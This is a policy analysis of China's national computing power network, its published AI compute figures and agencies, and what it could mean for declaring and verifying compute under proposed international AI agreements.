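# China's national computing power network and the verification of AI compute agreements

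## What China's national computing power network is

China's national computing power network (全国一体化算力网) is a state program to connect data centers across the country, so that officials can see how much capacity exists and customers in one region can use machines in another. It grew out of East Data West Computing (东数西算), a project the central government launched in February 2022 to steer new data centers toward designated regions, many of them in the energy-rich west. In People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center, a government research body, compares the network to the electricity grid, with data centers as the power stations and communications networks as the transmission lines.

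The program is domestic industrial policy, but it also matters for arms control. If governments agreed to limit the computing power used for AI, each would have to report what it holds, and the others would need a way to check the report. A state that already registers and monitors its data centers could find this easier than most. It could also keep the records to itself and use them only to manage its own economy. To judge which is more likely in China's case, we first need to know who owns the machines and what the published totals measure.

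### Compute and how Chinese officials count it

Compute is the capacity to do arithmetic. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of multiplications and additions that adjust the model's internal values. Producing each answer with the trained model, called inference, takes more arithmetic. Accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that perform many operations at once, do most of this arithmetic. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators that must constantly exchange results, so operators house them together in a data center, a site with fast cabling, cooling and a large power supply.

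Chinese planners distinguish three kinds of compute: general-purpose computing, supercomputing and "intelligent computing", the official term for AI compute. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies, sets goals for all three.

Officials state capacity in PFLOPS (10^15 floating-point operations per second) or EFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS). For intelligent computing, they add up the accelerators' peak speeds at 16-bit precision (FP16). *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, describes FP16 as a number format that trades accuracy for speed, which suits AI work.

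MIIT's latest count is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146 percent more than a year earlier. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports that Xie Cun, who heads the ministry's bureau for information and communications, announced the figure on October 20. MIIT was still using it on November 24, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026). At the end of June, the ministry had counted 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177 percent on the year, so the third quarter added 407 EFLOPS, or about 19 percent. The two growth rates imply roughly 790 EFLOPS in June 2025 and 1,050 in September 2025, an increase of about 265 in the same quarter a year earlier. Operators are therefore adding more capacity per quarter than they were a year ago, although the annual growth rate has fallen since June.

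An H100 peaks at about 1 PFLOPS in FP16, without the shortcuts that chipmakers use to advertise higher numbers, so 2,592 EFLOPS matches the peak speed of about 2.6 million H100s. The number of physical chips in China could be a good deal higher, because the stock mixes many models, some of them much slower than an H100.

Chips also run below their peak speed in practice, because their arithmetic units have to wait for data from memory and from neighboring chips. Some machines also stand idle. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an MIIT utilization rate of 71.4 percent for computing facilities nationwide, without explaining whether this refers to racks, chips or hours. Hanso cites much lower rates from the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association, which in May 2025 put rack utilization at 34 to 41 percent in three western clusters.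 Even a full rack can hold servers that are doing very little. Neither figure measures how much arithmetic the machines actually perform, so 2.6 million H100-equivalents is best read as a ceiling.

Comparisons with other totals go wrong easily, because the bodies that publish them count different things:

- Hanso reports a national total of 268 EFLOPS in September 2024, against a goal of 300 for 2025, but at 32-bit precision (FP32) and for all kinds of compute. Setting 268 beside 2,592 would suggest nearly tenfold growth in two years. Much of that gap could come from the number format alone, since an H100's FP16 peak is roughly fifteen times its standard FP32 peak.
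- The National Data Administration (NDA), the agency that coordinates the network, has a newer and broader number. Jiemian News' *我国算力总规模已达到310万PFLOPS，位居世界第二* (2026) put China's total computing power at 3.1 million PFLOPS, or 3,100 EFLOPS, on November 10. The report came without a precision or a counting date.
- The world's fastest supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops in the test behind the TOP500 ranking. That is a measured speed at 64-bit precision, and Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world, leads two* (2026) rightly warns that MIIT's national figure rests on a different measure.

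The NDA and MIIT totals are at least compatible. MIIT's AI figure would make up 84 percent of the NDA's total, and Liu Wenqiang, vice president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, puts the share of AI compute at about 80 percent. *大咖说丨刘文强：中国算力发展的十大趋势* (王, 刘 and 张, 2026) reports that he gave this estimate at a conference in Changsha on November 20, where he also said the 2,592 EFLOPS figure is for FP16. He expects AI capacity to approach 10,000 EFLOPS by 2030. His institute works closely with MIIT, so his estimate is not an independent check on the ministry's figure.

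### From hub approvals to the "six networks"

In the early 2000s China's government began large transfers of scarce resources between regions, moving water from south to north and electricity and gas from west to east. Hanso counts East Data West Computing as the fourth such project. It addresses a similar imbalance, since the coastal provinces have most of the customers but high building costs, while the interior has wind, sun and space. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs around 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, that the climate there cools servers naturally for nearly ten months a year, and that the signal delay to Beijing is no more than 5 milliseconds.

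Hanso traces the project to a March 2020 document from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, and to a pilot in Lanzhou that September. In May 2021 the NDRC proposed launching the project, with large-scale scheduling of computing power as one aim. A three-year plan in July set goals of 200 EFLOPS nationally and 60 percent utilization of data center racks. On February 17, 2022, the government gave notice to begin building eight national computing hub nodes and ten national data center clusters.

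In 2023, policymakers turned to connecting the hubs. In its October plan, MIIT asked for direct connections between clusters and for trials of platforms that could assign jobs across regions. In December, the NDRC and other agencies issued implementing opinions on "deepening" East Data West Computing and speeding up construction of the national integrated computing power network (document 1779 of 2023). People's Daily summarizes the aim as a network with connected scheduling that is easy to use, green and secure.

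MIIT's 2025 interconnection plan, the *算力互联互通行动计划*, called for common standards, a system of compute identifiers (standard codes for computing resources), and national, regional and industry platforms by 2026. By 2028, standardized interconnection of public computing power (公共算力) was to be largely in place across the country. The plan does not define "public", and a cluster that a company reserves for its own models may well fall outside the targets. At the end of September 2026, the national platform had assigned 11.98 million identifiers and gathered 362 EFLOPS of resources, according to UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). If the EFLOPS figure and the national AI total use the same precision, which UDN does not specify, the platform's resources equal about 14 percent of that total.

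The program became a much higher political priority in 2026, the first year of the 15th Five-Year Plan. In April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, placed computing among six infrastructure networks for priority construction. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：研究出台稳定房地产市场储备提振内需等政策* lists the others as water, new-type power grids, next-generation communications, urban underground pipes and logistics. The NDRC initially estimates that investment in the six networks and related fields will exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026. Guo Mingjun told People's Daily that new direct investment in computing alone should reach 4 trillion yuan over the plan's five years. Both figures are forecasts by officials with an interest in the program, but there is little doubt that investment will grow.

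On September 11, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, discussed the computing network at a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang. Xinhua's Chinese account, *国常会：进一步完善算力基础设施，积极推进关键技术和装备研发应用*, includes an instruction to strengthen the monitoring and scheduling of computing resources, along with the backbone fiber network. Its shorter English account, *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), omits monitoring and scheduling, so people who follow the program only in English get a less supervisory picture of it. Both accounts call for a greater role for market mechanisms.

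In October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines that again called for an integrated national network. A week later President Xi Jinping visited a computing site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* notes that he praised the region's green computing industry and warned against disorderly expansion.

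### The eight hubs and ten clusters

A hub is a region, and a cluster is a zone within it where the government wants to concentrate large data centers. The table follows Hanso, who compiled capacities and investors from a March 2025 Chinese industry survey. It lists only some of the investors, and some of those listed invested in the wider hub rather than the cluster.

| Hub | Cluster(s) | Capacity reported for 2024 | Investors include |
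|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 EFLOPS (FP32) | Alibaba, China Telecom, China Unicom |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | no total | Huawei, ByteDance, China Mobile |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | 50.6 EFLOPS | Baidu, ByteDance, China Unicom |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Sichuan 15, Chongqing 3 EFLOPS | CloudWalk, China Mobile, China Telecom |
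| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 EFLOPS | Huawei, Bank of China, China Telecom |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 EFLOPS | Tencent, Huawei, NetEase |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 EFLOPS | China Mobile, Purple Mountain Laboratories |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 EFLOPS (FP16) | Tencent, Baidu, Amazon Web Services |

The figures in the capacity column can't be reliably added up. Two are listed at different numerical precisions, most have no precision listed, and the identical values for Shaoguan and Horinger may be an error.

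In its 2023 action plan, MIIT gave the hubs different jobs. It asked the first four in the table to build in step with their regions' development strategies, and the other four to make better use of what they had and to complement the east. Officials have since added three zones for planning computing and electricity together, and now call the layout "8+10+3". People's Daily reports that by the end of 2025 the eight hubs were connected by 145 trunk cables, and a signal from any province could reach them within 20 milliseconds.

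Plenty of computing capacity is outside the eight hubs. Hanso found 37 data centers in Xinjiang under the Production and Construction Corps, a state body that runs farms, towns and companies there, with ten more under construction. Zhengzhou, in Henan province, which is not part of any hub, has an AI system with 100,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards. In an official forecast, Liu Wenqiang expects the hubs and the three electricity zones to hold nearly 90 percent of AI capacity by 2030, which would still leave about a tenth elsewhere.

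### Who runs what

No single ministry is in charge of the network. The NDRC plans the hubs and supervises the NDA, which has handled most of the coordination since 2023. The monitoring and scheduling platform on the NDRC and NDA side is still a trial. More than 20 scheduling operators had joined it by September 2026, and People's Daily reported that over 60 percent of national computing power was under unified monitoring.

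MIIT regulates the telecom industry and publishes the AI capacity figures. It has its own register and monitoring system, the China Computing Power Platform, which is also a marketplace. Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) reports that the platform has over 10,000 registered business users, more than 2,000 computing products and billions of monitoring records. At a conference in the same week as the People's Daily article, MIIT announced that integrated monitoring of computing power now worked nationwide. The two claims can both be true only if "nationwide" means that monitoring reaches across provinces, not that it covers every machine, or if the two systems count different things.

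A third system, the national supercomputing internet, belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology. It links supercomputing centers, and its core node is the machine in Zhengzhou, built by the company Sugon. That machine is also connected to the national network's scheduling system. The overlap is deliberate. In the 2025 plan, MIIT proposed to bring the supercomputing internet, local platforms and company platforms up to common standards rather than replace them.

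The state-owned telecom operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom do much of the building. They own data centers and long-distance fiber, and Hanso ranks them among the largest investors in East Data West Computing, alongside the private companies Huawei and Douyin (ByteDance's Chinese arm). Provincial governments set up leading groups to oversee construction, and many localities subsidize users with compute vouchers. Hanso relays reports that some local officials chased subsidies and overbuilt with no clear plan for who would use the capacity.

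Private firms have a large presence. China Daily reports that in the first half of 2026, 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had operations in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment above 200 billion yuan. In Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, 36 data centers serve Huawei, JD.com and other companies, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

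The network therefore consists of data centers with many owners and different chips and software, and of cables and platforms that let some of them trade work. Calling it "national" can mislead, because it is not one state-owned computer. Trading work between centers is also difficult. The Beijing association that Hanso cites described jobs written for graphics chips that arrived at centers with only ordinary processors, and some tasks that could not run at all. It also found that renting a private line of one gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, which for some jobs was 75 percent of the total bill. Data from Qingyang traveled west to Lanzhou before going to customers in the east.

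Engineers are working on this and report some success. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* in October 2026 that tests of AI training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart had reached 98 percent of single-site efficiency. Ginger River Review, which translated parts of the article, presents this as Liu's own report. A successful test would show that distant centers can share one job when engineers prepare them for it, but not that centers across the country routinely do so.

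The network's organization is even less settled. Liu Wenqiang, though optimistic about capacity, named effective monitoring and scheduling as a weak point and asked for uniform interfaces and metering standards. Zhang Huawei, a product manager for China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that it would have to be settled in practice whether the network would have a single dispatcher and how its members would divide the income.

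## What a compute agreement would ask a state to declare

No international agreement obliges China, the United States or any other country to declare its AI compute. Beijing and Washington have so far agreed to much less demanding measures. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump telling reporters that the United States was well ahead and "I'm not looking to open it up." The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Days later, in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in The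 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

China's system therefore has to be measured against researchers' proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed one, a full draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that halts the largest AI training runs. The researchers admit that the political will for this does not exist and that their numbers are guesses. The draft is still useful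 because it is strict, and a state that could meet its reporting rules could probably meet looser ones.

### The items in a declaration

Under the MIRI draft, each government has 120 days to send a register of its AI chip clusters to a new technical body, and must update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It leaves out owners and power, which other parts of the literature treat as important. Putting the proposals together, a full declaration would contain seven items:

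| Item | What the state would report | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The location of every facility above the threshold | Inspectors need to know where to go |
| Owners and users | Who owns the chips and who rents them | Someone has to answer for each cluster |
| Chip types and counts | The models and numbers at each site | Turns a list of buildings into a measure of capacity |
| Serial numbers | An identifier for each chip | Prevents a state from showing the same chips at two sites |
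| Network links | The speed of connections within and between clusters | Training needs faster links than inference does |
| Power | The site's supply and its actual draw | Gives a rough check on the number of chips and how hard they work |
| Large workloads | The code, data and planned size of big training runs | Shows what the capacity is for |

The case for listing users comes from work on export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) distinguish three things a verifier might want to establish: where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they do with it. A chip can be in an approved building and still serve a customer who should not have access to it. This matters in China, where many customers rent computing time remotely.

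Serial numbers would take the most work to collect. A complete list for China's stock, equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s, would probably have several million entries, and it would change constantly. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within a country, and counts broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

### How large a cluster has to be

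The MIRI draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about 15.8 PFLOPS at FP16) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a building, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, as would one CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's large AI server system.

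Scher and colleagues derive the number 16 from their limits on training. They would ban training runs above 10^24 total operations and require approval for those above 10^22. At 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed, and at half of peak performance, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the lower limit, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the 16-chip threshold by accident.

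Other proposals set the threshold much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds compute thresholds in only four. These are the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues that bans training above 10^25 operations but sets no cluster size. For comparison, the table also includes Executive Order 14110, a former American rule that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the order's reporting threshold for large clusters.

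| Proposal or rule | Oversight of a cluster starts at | Approximate H100s | Approximate power | Training banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 16 kilowatts | 10^24 operations |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 operations per second | 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10^27 operations |
| Aguirre | 10^18 operations per second | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10^27 operations |
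| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second, with links above 100 gigabits per second | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | no ban |

The H100 and power columns are conversions that assume FP16 performance and about one kilowatt per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten list no threshold in megawatts, but they give 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, as the size above which satellites can reliably spot a data center. Power would be a poor legal threshold because a cryptocurrency mine can draw as much as an AI cluster.

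Much of the spread comes from differences in the training limits. At Aguirre's line of 10^18 operations per second, a cluster running at full capacity would need about 32 years to reach his ban at 10^27 operations, so he can ignore anything smaller. The MIRI ban starts at a thousandth of that total, so it needs a lower line. Proposals also differ in how much ordinary computing they would disturb. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, because they want to leave smaller users alone.

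Two technical trends favor a lower threshold. Developers are getting better at splitting a training run across several sites, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Training methods are also becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10,000 chips would have to drop to about 370 within three years to cover equally capable models.

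### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between whether a declaration is correct (its entries are true) and whether it is complete (it leaves nothing out), and the same distinction applies to compute. Suppose China declares 8,000 accelerators at a site in Inner Mongolia. If inspectors count 8,000 chips there and the serial numbers match, the entry is correct, but the inspectors still don't know whether another 8,000 are running undeclared in a neighboring province.

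Baker and colleagues organize their work around a similar split. Verifiers would check that the declared uses of compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could take place in a secret data center, or in a known one during hours the operator has not accounted for.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to deal with those hours, called compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, the verifier tests the record, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The margin for error can be very small. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At half of peak FP16 speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 560,000 of them, or 2.6 percent. An operator that had honestly accounted for 97 percent of the site's time would still have enough left to break the MIRI limit.

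Finding secret sites is harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds come down, because a small data center looks like any other commercial building. If verifiers can't find secret sites, they can monitor only the chips that a state chooses to show them.

### Reporting capacity, limiting it, and limiting its use

How much a state has to declare depends on what it has promised. The simplest promise is to report capacity, for which a regularly updated register of sites, owners, chips and serial numbers is enough. A national total such as MIIT's would not be enough by itself, because foreign inspectors could not trace it to particular machines.

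A state that promises to limit capacity would have to declare all of this and how its stock of chips changes. The chips a country had at the start, plus those it made and imported, minus those it exported and destroyed, should equal the chips it has at the end. To check the sum, other parties need information from factories and customs offices as well as data centers. The MIRI draft would track chips from the manufacture of their memory and logic parts through packaging, testing and assembly, and would let the United States and China jointly cap annual production.

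An October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers proposes a more selective cap, which two of them discuss in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Other parties would then need to worry less about how people use the new chips, but someone would still have to keep track of the training-capable chips already in data centers.

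Limits on use require the most data. Under the MIRI draft, a state reports any training run above 10^22 operations before it starts and provides all the code and training data, along with an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. Operators also declare their other workloads, and the technical body may rerun some of them to check the declarations.

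Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests a milder measure in which AI companies would report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. He argues that nearly every restriction on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on these checked reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Any chips missing from the register of capacity could therefore be used to evade limits on use. Verifying those limits also intrudes much further on commercial and military secrets, since training code and data reveal far more about a company's models than a count of its chips does.

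### How other states would check

All checking would start from the state's own register. Inspectors could then visit declared sites, count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could begin immediately if governments granted access.

Devices could eventually do some of this work. Security features inside a chip could log its activity or show its rough location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Equipment beside the chips could intercept network traffic or measure power. Baker and colleagues believe that each of these methods could become strong enough to verify compliance alone. But many have yet to be built or stress-tested, and for now a determined state could probably get around them. Scher and colleagues expect it would take another two to five years to develop chip features that can withstand covert tampering by a state.

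To find undeclared sites, governments would rely on satellites, intelligence agencies and insiders. Satellites work well for sites above 10 megawatts that nobody is trying to hide. If a state actively conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues caution that their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

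### What the proposals expect of the domestic regulator

Foreign governments would depend heavily on the host state to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the register they propose would include clusters as small as 16. National authorities would do most of the searching for clusters between those sizes. They would legally require owners to report their clusters, review distributors' sales records, question technicians who build data centers, and send the police after smugglers. International inspectors would accompany the authorities and check their inventories. Owners could keep their chips, although some would have to move small clusters into larger monitored sites. Military and other sensitive sites could get less intrusive inspections, but the draft agreement does not exempt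 them from the register.

This assumes a regulator with legal power over every owner and enough staff to use it, which Western governments have not shown they have. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, and none of the three has an independent technical means of checking the figures.

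The proposals also assume, with less support, that the regulator will be honest with foreigners. Scher and Thiergart treat a well-resourced state as the most likely cheat. Scher and colleagues concede that their system may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines its own search for chips, in which case they would rely on intelligence and short-notice inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A regulator that can find every cluster in its country is also well placed to know which ones to leave off the register, so other parties would need to see both the register and how officials compiled it.

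## Three views of what the network offers an agreement

China's government already registers and monitors data centers, which is part of the work that these proposals assign to a domestic regulator. This could give China a head start on preparing a declaration. Alternatively, it could mainly strengthen the state's control at home and make cheating easier to organize. Or the system could have too many gaps to have much effect either way.

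Nobody seems to have argued any of these views in full. Few writers discuss both China's network and verification, so each argument here combines premises that different people have defended for other purposes.

### A head start on declaring compute

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. A state can declare only the chips it has found, and finding them takes time.
2. Chinese authorities have already begun to find and catalogue theirs, for domestic reasons.
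3. The government can order companies to supply whatever is missing, and some of the largest operators are state-owned.

If all three are true, China could file a first declaration sooner than a country without a register, and with fewer gaps.

Scher and Thiergart, writing about governments in general, want them to begin tracking AI chips before any agreement exists, require large providers to report the location of their data centers to domestic regulators, and inspect sites to ensure the reports are accurate. They also want to gather chips into fewer places, so that a later agreement would depend on fewer operators. One way to do this is to give universities and start-ups cheap access to shared machines, so that they don't need their own. China's hubs and subsidized rental market encourage similar concentration, although officials created them for other reasons. Scher and colleagues add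 that chips concentrated in declared facilities would be easier to disable if a state kept violating the agreement.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear treaties, recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that has the legal powers and precedents to let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) reports that platforms in all 31 mainland provinces, regions and municipalities now connect to MIIT's China Computing Power Platform, up from ten in August 2025. The platform's records could fill a gap in what outsiders know. Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect most existing capacity to enter an agreement through declarations, cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies but could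 attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. A Chinese register that named the owners of those 1.12 million chips would give other governments information they could not easily get themselves.

The value of a head start depends on what the agreement limits. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. If the checking equipment takes years, China's ability to finish its register a few months early matters little. A head start would matter much more for a simple exchange of capacity data or an emergency freeze.

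### An instrument of domestic control

A more skeptical argument starts with China's reasons for building the network. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, treats the network as an underexplored part of the country's push for self-reliance in AI while American export controls restrict its access to chips. Officials and experts quoted in *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025) talk about using computing resources more efficiently and strengthening core technologies such as AI chips. Xinhua lists policymaking, industry supervision and industrial innovation as uses for the monitoring data. The East Asian Institute's *China's AI Takes Off* (2026) links the wider AI build-out to digital governance and national security.

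A plan under discussion in June 2026 would have increased state control further. According to Quartz (2026), China Mobile and China Telecom would take primary responsibility for running the facilities, and at least 80 percent of hardware and software would have to come from Chinese vendors. Officials could pursue all of these aims without showing anything to foreigners.

On this view, the data are also closed to outsiders and likely to stay so. Peng reports in *China is spending billions on a national computing network* that Liu Liehong, head of the NDA, has said concentrating computing resources brings security challenges as well as efficiency. An official with that worry has a reason to keep site-level data secret. Chinese writing on global compute governance also does not necessarily support verification. The four proposals in the journal article *全球算力治理范式重构* are multilateral coordination,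 open technical standards, cooperation on green computing and help for countries with less capacity. They do not include declarations or inspections.

The last premise is that a government can hide a large cluster more easily when all the record-keepers answer to one political authority. To hide it, the government has to keep it out of the compute register, explain its electricity use, and make sure that its operator and suppliers give matching accounts. The conclusion is that China could come to know its own compute very well while other states learned little, and that it could produce an unusually consistent false declaration.

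Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, come closest to this view, although they do not discuss the network. They argue that Beijing favors AI arms control for two reasons: American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party ensured that Chinese companies did not, and a slowdown would help China because it is behind in AI models and hardware. The main precedents they cite are German violations of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet conduct in the Cold War and China's record on trade agreements.

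Dodge and Hochberg rightly argue that an agreement without checks would favor whichever side was more willing to cheat, but most verification researchers already assume that. Their case therefore also depends on their claim that verification against an adversary is almost impossible. They support it by noting that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. (According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this example.) The example is an effective objection to rules on how people use a finished model, but a much weaker one to counting chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own alternative, export controls that reach even the chips already in circulation, would also require someone to track hardware.

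The rest of the skeptical argument has weak points too. Governments can use systems for purposes their designers never intended, so the network's domestic origins don't settle whether China would use it for a declaration. Central records can also make concealment harder as well as easier. To hide a cluster that already appears in the NDA's data, MIIT's platform, a provincial system and a power company's bills, officials would have to alter all of them, and everyone who works with those records would be a possible witness. Keeping a site out of the records from the start would be safer, so central control most helps a government that decides to hide a site before building it.

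### Too patchy for either

The third view is that Beijing knows and controls less than the first two arguments require. National agencies keep separate systems, local governments have reasons to exaggerate, and private companies can keep their best chips outside the network. If this view is right, China could not make an accurate declaration quickly, and it would also struggle to coordinate a false one.

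*打造中国式现代化的数字基座* (Chen Wanling and Wang Xiaochen, 2024) provides much of the argument about local governments. The two legal scholars describe a fragmented market for compute in which regions have little motivation to take part, find it hard to communicate and don't much trust one another. A region that hosts data centers may lose tax revenue to other regions and use up its carbon quota. They propose fiscal transfers, a local tax on computing resources and a system for sharing tax revenue. They write about market integration, but a province that gains little from joining the network also has little reason to report to it carefully.

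Some local figures look doubtful. Hanso found official documents that set a goal of 800 EFLOPS for Zhongwei, in Ningxia, by 2027. All of Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, and Hanso considers the goal unfeasible. Because the 800 EFLOPS figure is a target rather than a count of existing capacity, it suggests ambition more than false reporting. Zhongwei now rewards data center builders only after they have found clients and installed equipment.

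Exaggerated chip counts could make it easier to hide later additions under an agreement. Suppose a local government reports 10,000 accelerators to win subsidies when only 7,000 exist. If China copies that figure into its declaration and nobody counts the chips, the operator could later add 3,000 without reporting them, and the total would still match the declaration. If the agreement capped capacity, officials who had gained by overstating their chips would also now gain by understating them. Inspectors would therefore need to count the chips at the start, even if they suspected only overstatement.

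The premise about private firms has the least direct support. The targets in MIIT's 2025 interconnection plan cover only "public" computing power, so private firms could keep their best chips to themselves, but the plan does not show that they do.

Technical fragmentation is better documented, but it affects a declaration less directly than poor inventories do. In April 2026, experts were still reviewing draft standards for pooling AI compute and connecting it to the network, according to SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026). An official can count chips in incompatible machines, since a list can include Nvidia and Huawei accelerators that can't work on the same job. Xinhua, however, names unclear inventories and delayed monitoring among the challenges that MIIT's platform was meant to solve.

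### How a treaty could fail inside China

Even a good national register would depend on people further down to obey the rules. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, calls for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems. It would leave much of the enforcement to national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", who could stop training runs, revoke licenses and in extreme cases dissolve companies. That fits poorly with China's political economy, and compliance could break down at four levels:

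- **The regulator.** Chinese agencies answer to political leaders and face pressure from ministries, provinces and favored companies. A regulator might begin by overlooking a slightly understated training run, and end by knowingly protecting a forbidden one.
- **Local government.** Local leaders gain from growth, investment and prestige, so they may shield an AI company that brings all three. During the national air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them.
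- **The company.** A developer could train parts of a model separately, each below the reporting threshold, on a mixture of local and gray-market chips, and then combine them. Internal review boards may not stop this. At the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect excessive user data, internal oversight was weak.
- **The central government.** China has reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips and markets. As its own industry improves, it would lose less by leaving or cheating.

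These dangers count against a treaty that relies on an independent Chinese regulator, though none of them is unique to China. The United States, as the current leader in AI, could also decide that an agreement was no longer in its interest.

China's civil nuclear sector suggests a more realistic design. The China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration both belong to Party-led ministries, so neither is independent in the sense that *A Narrow Path* requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still carries out treaty-based inspections in China alongside them. A compute agreement could likewise require technical competence, openness and outside oversight without requiring political independence. International staff could also train and equip local offices, which would improve local enforcement and let the staff see how that enforcement worked.

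The comparison is limited because nuclear power stations are few and easy to find, while AI chips can be housed in ordinary commercial buildings. Chinese leaders may also accept inspection of a reactor more readily than restraints on a technology they consider central to national power.

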